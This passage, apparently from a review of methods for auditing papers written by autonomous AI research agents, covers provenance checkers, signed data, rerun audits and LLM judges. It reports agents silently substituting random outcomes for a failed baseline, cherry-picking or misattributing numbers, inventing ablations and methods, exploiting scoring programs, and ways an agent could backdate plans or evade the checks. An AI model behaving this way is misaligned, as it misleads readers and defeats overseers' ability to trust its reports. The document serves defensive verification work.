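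One project tested whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. The plan included control tests, such as repeating the analysis with shuffled satellite data, and a rule for qualifying the claim if the controls did as well as the real data. The controls did as well, but the draft abstract claimed the improvement without qualification. The reviewer noticed that the agent had ignored its own rule, and the final paper stated that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established". In another project, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results. The agent added them after the review.

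These were problems of selective reporting, but a committed plan would also help to expose a substitution. The three-arm project's plan would list 200 calls to the rival's service and specify what to do if the service failed. Outcomes from a random number generator would then contradict the plan, even if nobody had thought to prohibit that fallback.

Plans sometimes have to change for good reasons, so the record should accept dated amendments. The registered plan for Fujimura's own evaluation, for example, excluded a pilot project and called for five new ones. After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot and run one fewer project, and reported the change as a deviation. Readers can judge the change because the original plan still exists.

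One weakness of Fujimura's study is that the agent kept its plans in its own directory. Git lets users rewrite earlier versions and choose their dates, so an agent could write a plan after seeing the results and backdate it. The pipeline can prevent this by depositing the plan's hash outside the agent's control before the experiment starts. The study also lacks a comparison group that worked without committed plans, and the reviewer reran the agent's own code, which would reproduce any error in it.

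### False entries and signed instrument data

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since its hash was deposited, but not that the entry was true when the agent wrote it. If the agent had recorded 0 time-outs at the start, the toy chain would have ended in 669 and every later check would have passed.

Physical experiments have the same problem, since an intact log can contain a synthetic instrument file. The instrument can provide stronger evidence by signing its data.

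To sign its data files, an instrument needs a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. After each measurement, it uses the key to calculate a digital signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that file, but cannot use the public key to produce a new signature. A gate could then block the label "real" for any instrument file without a valid signature.

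The instrument should sign each measurement together with a code that the pipeline issued for that run and a running count of measurements. The code would prevent an agent from reusing a signed file from an earlier experiment. The count would help to reveal selective reporting. If the agent submitted measurements 41 and 44, an auditor could ask what happened to 42 and 43.

A valid signature shows that a file came from a device with a certain key, but not that the device held the right sample or had been calibrated. A person could connect a signal generator to the instrument's input, and the instrument would correctly sign its recording of the artificial signal. If the key is on a laboratory computer that the agent controls, the agent may be able to sign any file.

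A signature also covers only the exact file the instrument produced. When an agent removes noise or calculates an average, the result is a new file without the instrument's signature. The laboratory therefore has to keep the signed original, along with ordinary provenance records that connect it to the number in the paper. Older instruments may be unable to sign files, and rejecting unsigned files would exclude many genuine measurements.

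None of the trials described so far used signed files, so the case for them rests on how signatures work. In the three-arm project, if the rival's service signed each answer together with its test item, the pipeline could require 200 valid signatures before labelling the accuracy as real. The 98 random successes would have no signatures. The group that runs the service would have to agree to sign its answers.

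## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A protected log can show that the rival's service never responded, but someone still has to connect the log to the 49% in the paper. A claim-to-evidence check tests whether a reported number comes from the result the paper attributes it to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built such a check and tried it on the papers from *Into the Unknown*, whose public release includes nearly everything the agents wrote to disk.

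### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious test is to search the agent's output files for the reported number. It fails because the files contain so many numbers. Suppose a paper reports an error of 0.437, and the files hold 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that at least one of them rounds to 0.437 is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%,

even if the agent invented the number. A single training log can hold more values than that.

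Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether searching the agent's files for a reported number can catch errors. They shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and the search still found matches for 88% of the altered numbers. In two samples of numbers that people had traced by hand, the search accepted 87% and 95% of those that the evidence did not support.

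Searching the files for a reported number can show that the number is there, but not which run produced it. A search can't detect a number attributed to the wrong run, because such a number is in the files by definition.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out what was wrong with the unsupported numbers, two members of the research team labelled 256 numbers from a sample of 18 papers. They could see the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's files, and could open other files, but could not see the checker's verdicts.

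Of the 256 numbers, 45 were not results at all, but settings such as thresholds, or extraction errors. Another 158 were traceable, meaning that a result file gave the same value for the quantity the paper described. That left 53 unsupported numbers. For 47 of them, the value existed in the files but belonged to something else, and for 6 the team found no source. The sample contained more of the easily verified numbers than a typical paper does. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. (This is a share of the unsupported numbers, not of all the numbers in the papers.)

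| What the paper reported | Where the value occurred in the files |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The final fidelity of the baseline run |
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | The error of an arm that used a learned encoder |
| An average over three random seeds | The result for one seed |
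| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum operation | A timing line that recorded 1.57 seconds |

The first error in the table would matter most to a reader, since it credits the new method with the baseline's performance.

A missing source does not prove fabrication. Some of the six numbers came from earlier publications, and others looked like values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. A number can also be roughly right without being based on data. One of the Earth science agents described by Kuznetsov and colleagues wrote that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The figure was about right, but it came from the language model's general knowledge, and nothing in the answer distinguished it from the numbers based on data.

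A match elsewhere in the files also doesn't prove misattribution. The agent may have copied the 1.57 from the timing line by mistake, or it may have invented an overhead of 1.57 that happened to equal a time in seconds. If 88% of deliberately wrong numbers match something, many invented numbers will too. Misattribution is probably the main problem, since most of the examples in the table have a plausible source in a related run, but the split of 47 to 6 makes fabrication look rarer than it may be.

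The labels seem fairly reliable. The two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after the first had revised four labels that broke the team's written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 5 changed, all towards "wrong source", so the early labels may have been too generous to the agents.

### How the checker works

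The checker uses no language model, so it gives the same answer each time. It first extracts claims from the paper's source text. A claim is a number with a decimal point, percent sign or scientific exponent, together with its context. For a number in a sentence, the context is the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it is the row label, column header and caption. The checker skips whole numbers because most are counts, years or indices, so it would have ignored the 392 kilometres. The evaluation also leaves out numbers with one significant digit.

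Next, the checker indexes the result files. It creates an entry for each number in a data file or log and takes the entry's context from surrounding names, such as the column header, the log line and the file path. It leaves out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also skips long lists of raw data, since papers rarely take summary figures from them.

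The checker then looks for entries that round to the reported number at its reported precision. An entry of 0.87487 matches a claim of 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

To choose among the matches, the checker compares words. If C is the set of meaningful words in the claim's context and E is the set in the entry's context, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words that both contain and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in the two together. Shared words raise the score. Dividing by the size of the combined set stops an entry with a very long context from scoring well just because it contains a bit of everything. The best match must score at least 0.12.

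Finally, the checker repeats the process with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different numbers. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749 itself. If a decoy finds an entry that fits the sentence as well as the real number's best match does, the words do not single out the real number. The checker calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / 11

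and requires p to be at most 0.1. With no such decoy, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. With one, it is 2/11, or about 0.18, so a single decoy is enough to fail the claim.

A claim that passes both tests is "certified". If the number has no usable match, the claim is "untraced", and anything else is "unattributed".

Alfaqeeh and colleagues illustrate this with two claims. One paper reported that a "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749 bits. This value matched two entries, and the better match was named `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a value of 0.87487. It scored 0.38, no decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that read raw sensor data. That value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match, a training setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker left the claim unattributed.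 The annotators agreed with both verdicts.

Decoys can catch a number attributed to the wrong arm, as the three-arm project shows. Suppose its results file, `results.json`, stores the three accuracies under names like `arms.baseline.accuracy`, and the paper wrongly says, "The baseline reaches 58% accuracy on the test items." The only entry matching 58% belongs to the new method. The sentence has five meaningful words (baseline, reaches, accuracy, test, items), and so does the entry (results, arms, new, method, accuracy). They share one of nine distinct words, so the score is 1 / (√9 × √5) ≈ 0.15, which passes the threshold. But one of the decoys is 52%, the baseline's true accuracy. Its entry shares both "baseline" and "accuracy" with the sentence and scores about 0.34, so the checker does not certify the claim.

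The checker caught the false sentence partly by luck. The decoys for 58% are all even numbers, so if the baseline had scored 51%, no decoy would have matched and the checker would have certified the sentence.

### What a verdict is worth

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the two thresholds before anyone labelled a number. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers drawn after development ended, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. A certified number is therefore very likely to come from the result the paper names, though the experiment itself may still be poor.

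The checker's coverage, the share of all results that it certifies, was only 23%. Of the 126 results it did not certify, 80 were traceable. Anyone who treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore reject more traceable results than untraceable ones.

The team examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases the checker found the correct entry and no decoy scored as well, but the score fell just below the threshold, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and their descriptions diluted the word overlap. In 6 cases the decoys matched equally well, as happens in large grids of similar results. In the other 18 a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with an uninformative name. Clearer names in the result files would probably help the checker more than a better scoring formula. Replacing the word count with a language-based measure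 of similarity made the checker worse, because a name like `rel_l2_std` has to match exactly, or a standard deviation could be mistaken for a mean.

The share of a paper's numbers that the checker certifies is a poor way to compare agents. Across 99 papers, the checker certified on average 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, because in the labelled sample the checker found 50% of Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the others'. But they deliberately drew about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, which pushes both figures towards one half for any agent. After correcting for this, they estimate that the checker finds about a third of traceable numbers. If it found a third in every paper, and 92% of its certifications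 were correct, it could certify at most about 36% of a paper's numbers. It must therefore have found a much larger share of Astra's traceable numbers, so the gap between agents partly reflects how easily the checker could read their files.

The checker certified only 14% of the numbers Claude Opus 5.5 reported, yet 99% of them appeared somewhere in its files. The benchmark's judge also failed it on only 14% of the criteria about tracing numbers.

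### Adding a language model

A language model can judge whether a sentence and an entry mean the same thing even when they share few words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three closest entries, as the annotators had been given. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 existed in the files but belonged elsewhere.

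The model accepts more numbers than the checker does, both traceable and untraceable, so these counts make it look worse than it is. On the 129 results that the team had not used for tuning, 89% of the numbers the model accepted were traceable, the same share as for the checker.

| Verdict on the number | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept it | 52 | 51 (98%) |
| Only the language model accepts it | 50 | 40 (80%) |
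| Only the checker accepts it | 5 | 0 |
| Neither accepts it | 22 | 3 (14%) |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having the checker certify the numbers it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review. The third row, which contains only five numbers, suggests a stricter rule in which the model also examines the certified numbers and the pipeline accepts only those that pass both tests. A person would trace the others, starting with those that neither method accepts and those that only the checker accepts. In this sample, a person would have had to trace 77 numbers instead of 129, and the pipeline would have accepted one misattributed number.

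*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) also compares an ordinary program with language models. The program, ARATest, checks relations between numbers. A researcher or agent restates a claim in a fixed form, such as "method A scores higher than method B on these four datasets", and ARATest tests whether the linked evidence satisfies it. In a trial with 553 faults planted in results tables, ARATest caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 intact controls. Two language-model judges given the same evidence caught 342 and 319 of the faults.

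ARATest is also precise but narrow. Only 54 of the 243 claims that He and colleagues examined could be put in a suitable form and linked to evidence, and the program reached a verdict on 40 of those. It found two errors in published papers, where the text contradicted a table in the same paper, and the papers' authors confirmed both.

### Building the link before the paper exists

This matching is necessary because the agents typed numbers into their papers without recording which run produced them. A pipeline can avoid most of the guesswork by storing each number's source run when the agent writes the number.

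*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, a pipeline that turns a dataset into a paper in which every number taken from the results is a link. A reader can click from the number to the formula behind it, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code that wrote the file. Despite these links, Ifargan and colleagues found serious mistakes in the analysis or its interpretation in 2 of 10 papers on questions the system had chosen itself.

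*AutoResearchClaw* keeps a registry of every value that the experiments produced under each condition. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. If a number in the abstract or the results section has no match under the right condition, the pipeline rejects the draft. The team tested this check by switching it off on ten topics. The number of papers that passed automated review rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

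DREAMS (Density Functional Theory Based Research Engine for Agentic Materials Simulation; *DREAMS*, 2025) is a University of Michigan agent system that requires a reference for each reported result. According to *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, a University of Michigan web page about features still in development, each tool result gets a unique reference when the tool runs. The stored record contains the value, the tool's settings, the agent's reasons for those settings and the references of any earlier results used. Only a tool call can create such a record.

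A DREAMS agent must cite a record whenever it reports a number or sets a parameter that a person has marked as sensitive. A program first checks that the record exists and contains the same value. A separate language-model agent then judges whether the source makes sense. It should reject, for example, a setting for one part of a simulation that cites a test of a different part. A supervising agent also lists in advance the results that the report must include, so the writing agent cannot leave out an inconvenient one.

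A reference leads to only one record, which removes the ambiguity in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker, where the value 0.1000 led to 24 records. However, agents must use the system's tools from the start, while the checker works on existing files. In one DREAMS run, the judge also accounted for about 10% of the tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

The developers tested the judge on 145 cases, 83 of which were fakes written to look convincing. Claude Fable 5 approved 3 of the fakes and flagged 1 of the 62 legitimate results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved only 1 fake but flagged 10 legitimate results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 7 fakes and flagged 8 legitimate results. The true error rates may be higher, because the developers wrote the fakes themselves and adjusted the judge's rules using the same cases.

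### Numbers that trace to a simulated result

In the three-arm project, the checker would pass the sentence "The rival method reaches 49% accuracy on the test items". The results file contains 0.49 under `arms.rival.accuracy`. That entry has four meaningful words (results, arms, rival, accuracy), two of which are among the six in the sentence. The score is 2 / (√8 × √6) ≈ 0.29, well above the threshold. The decoys are the other odd percentages from 39% to 59%, and none of them matches any accuracy in the file. Passing the claim is correct by the checker's own definition, because the number does come from the entry for the rival's accuracy.

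A language model given the same sentence and entry would have no basis for flagging a problem. A registry would list 0.49 as an output of the rival's run. DREAMS would give it a valid reference if one tool contained both the service call and the fallback. None of these studies tested a silent fallback, so these are inferences from how the methods work.

In one *AutoResearchClaw* project, all eight methods under comparison produced identical errors of zero. The paper passed the number check because the zeros were real logged values, but they could not answer the research question. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes SAGE, a pipeline that blanks any number in a results table that doesn't match one of its measured values. SAGE's main numbers generally traced to real runs, but its papers sometimes named datasets, models or statistical tests that the code had not used. The same evaluation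 found that a paper by version 2 of The AI Scientist claimed to use MadGraph and Pythia, two programs that simulate particle collisions, when the code had instead fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself.

Tracing therefore has to include the evidence label. Once the check finds the entry behind a number, it should compare the label stored with that entry to the paper's description of the number.

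| Result of the trace | Evidence label | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|---|
| Source found | Real | Accept the number's origin |
| Source found | Simulated | Accept it only if the sentence or table discloses the simulation |
| Source found | Placeholder | Remove the number |
| Source found | Unknown | Ask a person to investigate the run |
| No source found | None to read | Ask a person to look for the source, then read its label |

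For the rival's 49%, the check would find the entry, see that it is labelled "simulated" and stop the paper, because the sentence presents the number as the rival's accuracy. The check needs the trace to identify which sentence uses the simulated value, and it needs the label because the 49% matches an entry in the results file and would otherwise be certified.

This combination depends on honest record-keeping. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) warns that researchers control their own experiment logs, so they can choose what to record and can change the logs before sharing them. An agent that sets its own labels has the same control, which is another reason to have the wrapper set them.

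The check also has to cover claims that contain no figure to look up, such as the paper's "nine-point improvement over the rival method". Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program would not extract "nine-point", because the number is spelled out. ARATest could test whether the new method beats the rival, but the claim would pass because 58% is more than 49%. To catch the false comparison, the pipeline has to identify both accuracies behind it and label the difference "simulated" under the rule for derived results.

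## Auditing a finished project

Tracing can expose a problem with a single number, such as the rival method's 49%, but a large project may contain dozens of experimental arms and hundreds of numbers, and somebody has to decide which to check. An audit is a systematic comparison of a finished paper with the project's own records. The auditor may be a person or a program, but should not have taken part in the project. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reviewing agents inside research pipelines often work from the same record as the writing agent. Such a reviewer can confirm that a paper is internally consistent and still miss an error made before the writing began.

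### The order of work

The auditor first obtains the paper, the code, the trace log (the record of the agent's actions, tool calls and outputs) and the result files. If the pipeline deposited hashes outside the agent's control, the auditor can use them to check whether the files have changed since. The code must include every file the run used. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) reran programs from five pipelines, and 5 of the 15 from AutoResearchClaw crashed because helper files were missing. The scoring software gave the crashed programs fallback scores, which differed from the scores in the papers. An auditor who overlooked the crashes could have taken these differences as evidence of false claims.

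Next, the auditor lists every arm with its run and its evidence label. The list should come from the code and the log, because the paper may leave arms out. A logged arm that is missing from the paper may point to selective reporting, and an arm that appears only in the paper may be invented, like the ablation studies that Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent made up. If the pipeline stored no labels, the auditor initially labels every arm "unknown".

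The auditor then reruns a random sample of the arms, after changing each script to stop at any failed step. Otherwise, a matching number may come from a silent fallback. For example, if the rival's service is still down when the auditor reruns the three-arm project's original script, the fallback will run again. The auditor will probably see a number close to the paper's 49% and may conclude that the result is valid.

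If the service is working again, comparing rerun and saved outcomes item by item is more informative than comparing totals. A deterministic method should reproduce its saved outcomes on nearly every item. If the saved outcomes were coin tosses, they would match the rival's true outcomes on only about half of the items, whatever the rival's accuracy. Rerunning 50 items would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, which saves money when an arm is expensive to run.

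Where results vary from run to run, the auditor needs a tolerance. Meng and colleagues ran each scoring program five times and accepted a difference of up to

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|),

where s̄ is the average score and σ its standard deviation. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation 0.5, the tolerance is 3%, so a paper could report anything from 48.5 to 51.5.

The next step is to compare the paper's methods with the code. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) provides a checklist for confirming that every function and file named in the report exists, that parameter values match the code, that the described architecture matches the way the components connect, and that experimental values match the raw result files. Rasheed and colleagues describe such a mismatch in a project by The AI Scientist. The plan was to run cross-validation, which splits the data into parts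 and holds back each in turn for testing, with several different numbers of parts. Later versions of the code used only one number, but the paper still described them all.

To find out which lines of the rival's script ran, the auditor also needs the log.

The auditor then traces the headline numbers (those in the abstract and the main table). A claim-to-evidence checker can do part of the tracing. The auditor also reads the labels of all the results behind each number.

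Finally, the auditor records what nobody could check, and why. For example, Meng and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the score check because its score depended partly on machine speed. Users of the checklist in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* are instructed to skip unverified issues when repairing a report. That is sensible for an editor, but an auditor should list these issues, or readers will assume that the unchecked parts passed.

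### How many arms to rerun

Suppose the invented project grows to 40 arms, and 4 of them have the label "real" although their results are simulated. The auditor reruns 10 arms at random and always recognises a mislabelled one. The audit finds nothing only if all four mislabelled arms are among the 30 that the auditor left out. The probability of that is 30/40 for the first, 29/39 for the second, and so on, so the probability of finding at least one is

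1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%.

| Mislabelled arms among 40 | Rerun 10 | Rerun 20 | Rerun 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% | 99.8% |

If an auditor reruns 10 of a project's 40 arms, chosen at random, and finds none mislabelled, that is weak evidence that the whole project is correctly labelled. The sample would contain no mislabelled arms 30% of the time if the project had four, and 75% of the time if it had one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single mislabelled arm, the auditor would have to rerun 38 of the 40.

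These figures are also correct only if the auditor recognises every mislabelled arm in the sample. If the auditor recognises a mislabelled arm only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the four in a sample of 10 falls from 70% to about 60%.

The auditor should always check the arms behind the headline numbers, those labelled "unknown", and those whose logs contain errors or implausibly short running times. Random sampling works best for the remaining arms. Arms that share code can also share a fault, so an auditor who finds a silent fallback in one arm should check the others that call the same function. The auditor should draw the random sample only after the agent has handed over its files, since otherwise the agent could fix only the sampled arms.

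### What the log and the code add

Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. They used projects by Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, and looked for four pitfalls: choosing an unsuitable benchmark, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting which run to report by its test score. For each pitfall, they assembled 100 projects with it and 100 without.

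Some pitfalls were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples of leakage and metric misuse by hand. To plant a leak, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data, and edited the log to match.

The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate instructions for each pitfall. It received only the paper in one setting, and the paper, log and code in the other.

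| Pitfall | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with log and code | False alarms, with log and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor classified 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, about the same as random guessing, and 74% with the log and the code. The F1 score, which combines the share of pitfalls caught with the share of flags that are right, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four pitfalls. With 200 projects per setting, the published accuracies imply much larger p-values for some pitfalls, such as about 0.002 for the choice of benchmark, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

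Even when this auditor has the log and the code, a flag from it is not enough to justify an accusation. Suppose 20 of 100 projects contain a pitfall. At its overall detection and false-alarm rates, the auditor would flag about 16 of them and 24 of the other 80, so only 40% of its flags would be correct. About 4 of the 60 projects it passed would also contain the pitfall. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a pitfall from 20% to about 7%, which is useful for deciding what to read first but does not show that a paper is free of the pitfall.

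The experiment may overstate how well auditing works, because Luo and colleagues edited the logs to record the planted leaks, whereas an agent's own log may omit the relevant step. The auditor received the log and the code together, so the results cannot show how much each helped. None of the four pitfalls was a simulated result reported as real. The model dates from 2025, so a current one might do better.

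### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng and colleagues at Google audited 75 papers with four checks. The first reruns the submitted program and compares its score with the one in the paper. The second uses language models to look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. The third looks up every reference in academic databases. The fourth uses language models to compare the paper's method section with the code, and counts only a fundamentally different algorithm as a mismatch.

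The papers came from five pipelines, all of which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pipeline wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as placing language models on graphics processors. Meng and colleagues had built one of the pipelines, ScientistOne.

| Pipeline | Papers with a reproducible score | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that do not exist | Papers whose method matched the code |
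|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Of the 60 papers, 18 failed the score check, but Meng and colleagues do not list invented scores among the causes. AutoResearchClaw's failures came from missing files, a modified scoring program and random variation. One of DeepScientist's papers treated a measure where lower is better as one where higher is better, so the worst result appeared to be the best.

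Meng and colleagues found that four of The AI Scientist's seven failures were misattributions. In one paper, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation run. They call the pattern cherry-picking, because the writing agent saw the scores from every stage and chose the most favourable. But one of the four papers reported a lower score than its program achieved, which looks more like poor bookkeeping.

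Mismatches between the method a paper describes and its code are similar to the problem of hidden substitutes. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in separate phases, and its writing agent described methods without seeing how the program worked. Some of its papers named a different class of algorithm from the one in the code, and some did not disclose fallback paths. AutoResearchClaw checks its numbers against a registry, but this did not prevent these errors because a number can be correct even when the paper misdescribes how the program produced it.

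The score check would not have caught the fallback in the three-arm project, because it reruns only the submitted method. It would have confirmed the new method's 58% without checking the rival's 49%. An audit of a comparison has to rerun the baselines as well.

A majority vote among language-model judges can also pass a violation that some of them flag. In one paper by AI-Researcher, the program was supposed to reorder a table so that a language model could process it faster. It moved values between columns within each row, which improved the score but destroyed the table. One of DeepScientist's programs did the same, but only two of five judges flagged it, so it passed. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of spotting a violation, a majority vote of five will miss it about 68% of the time. An auditor should send a program to a person if any judge flags it.

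Meng and colleagues designed ScientistOne around the same requirements as the audit. Before writing the paper, the pipeline discards programs flagged for breaking the rules, and a verifier then compares the draft's claims with their sources. Its high marks show that a pipeline can be built to pass these checks, but they are weaker evidence about faults that the checks do not cover.

Meng and colleagues also adapted the competing pipelines to the tasks. The AI Scientist needed the most rewriting because its instructions were written for training neural networks. Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations to this mismatch and advise against comparing it with the other pipelines on the rule and method checks.

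Some of ScientistOne's leads are small. Chance could easily explain the difference between its 14 matching papers and AI-Researcher's 12. On the score check, it beat DeepScientist by one paper. Its lead on references is much clearer, at least over DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, which wrote references from the model's memory. ScientistOne takes every reference from a database.

For ScientistOne only, Meng and colleagues also checked whether each number in the papers matched the log line the writing agent had cited for it. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched (98%). The check allowed a difference of 5%, so it would accept a reported accuracy of 50% when the logged value was 52%.

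The one ScientistOne paper whose described method did not match its code reported a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives that phrase as an example of what the competing pipelines wrote. The auditors' own human reviewers checked every flag from the first three checks and a sample of the method verdicts, so an audit by another group would be stronger evidence for the ranking.

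### When two judges disagree

The result of an audit by a language model also depends on which model is used. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in Into the Unknown, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of them again with the same instructions, criteria and grading code. The two models reached the same pass-or-fail verdict on the integrity checks for 22 of the 30 papers.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 passed it | Claude Opus 5.5 failed it |
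|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra passed it | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra failed it | 7 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. GPT-6 Astra failed 24 papers, and an author it accused could point out that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 7 of them. But those 7 are more than half of the papers Claude Opus 5.5 passed, so its pass would be poor grounds for clearing a paper. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it is unknown which judge was right more often.

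Having the same judge grade a paper again would not help much. When judges regraded papers, each judge's verdicts on individual checks matched its earlier ones at least 93% of the time. Repetition can remove random errors, but a judge that misinterprets a criterion will probably do so each time.

As a judge, Claude Opus 5.5 marked fewer checks as failed than GPT-6 Astra did. The gap was 8.6 percentage points for papers by Anthropic's models, 2.2 for papers by OpenAI's models and 3.8 for papers by open-weight models. Claude could be favouring models from its own company, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain part of the gap. Until somebody tests this on more papers, an auditor would do well to use judges from two companies and have a person read the papers on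 which they disagree.

### When people check the flags

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so their judgements also need to be compared with human judgement. Woo and colleagues had three people check 270 of the flags that AI judges raised in papers by YouRA, The AI Scientist v2 and MLR-Agent.

| Type of flag | Flags checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented method | 102 | 92 (90%) |
| Faked experimental results | 85 | 64 (75%) |
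| Mathematical error | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Nonexistent or incorrect citation | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Total | 270 | 203 (75%) |

An accusation of faked results based on a single flag would be wrong about a quarter of the time (95% confidence interval 17% to 35%). Flags on citations were little better than a coin toss, but an auditor can usually check a citation by looking it up in a database.

The three people checked only what the judges had flagged, so the study measures false alarms but not misses. A paper without flags may still contain faked results. To estimate the misses, people would also have to check a random sample of unflagged results.

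Human confirmation of a flag can also be disputed. A fourth person re-examined 90 of the flags and agreed with the first verdict on 69 (Cohen's kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In 18 of the 21 disagreements, the fourth person was stricter. An accusation should therefore rest on evidence that others can examine, such as a log containing 200 time-outs and no answers from the rival's service, rather than on how many judges flagged the paper.

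### Measuring how easy a paper is to audit

The audits above test whether a paper's claims are true to its records. Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard, Auditable Autonomous Research, for measuring how well a paper lets somebody find out. It has four measures:

- Provenance coverage concerns how many of the claims have a link to evidence.
- Provenance soundness concerns whether the linked evidence supports the claim.
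- Contradiction transparency concerns whether the paper or its records reveal conflicting evidence.
- Audit effort is the work that checking the claims takes.

The three-arm paper shows why one measure is not enough. If it made four claims (the three accuracies and the nine-point lead) and linked each to the results file, its coverage would be four out of four, but its soundness would be only two out of four, because the rival's accuracy and the lead both depend on random draws.

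Contradiction transparency would involve the network record, which shows 200 requests and no answers. If the paper's records linked that entry to the rival's accuracy as conflicting evidence, the auditor could find the problem in minutes. Otherwise, audit effort would be higher because the auditor would have to search the whole log.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the need for such links with another project by The AI Scientist. Its goal was to train neural networks with fewer resources without losing accuracy. The new method raised accuracy but used more resources. The paper nevertheless presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Even if every number had been correct and traceable, the conclusion would still have contradicted the stated goal.

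*From Fluent to Verifiable* is a perspective paper, and its abstract gives no results from applying the four measures. None of the audits described here used all four together. The closest result is from ScientistOne, where 98% of the numbers in its papers matched the log lines cited for them. That check covers parts of the first two measures, for numerical claims in one pipeline.

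## Disclosure rules, and checks when no records are available

An auditor with the project's log can see that the rival's service timed out 200 times. Most readers have only the paper, so they depend on what it discloses. If it doesn't disclose a substitute, the published data may still contain signs of one, but those signs are getting harder to find.

### What to disclose, and where

The worst sentence in the three-arm paper is "Our method reaches 58% accuracy, a nine-point improvement over the rival method." Adding a one-word label, as in "The rival method scored 49% (simulated)", would not be enough, because a reader could take "simulated" to mean that the team had rebuilt the rival method and tested the copy. A general statement that AI tools assisted with the analysis would help even less, because it is not tied to any particular number.

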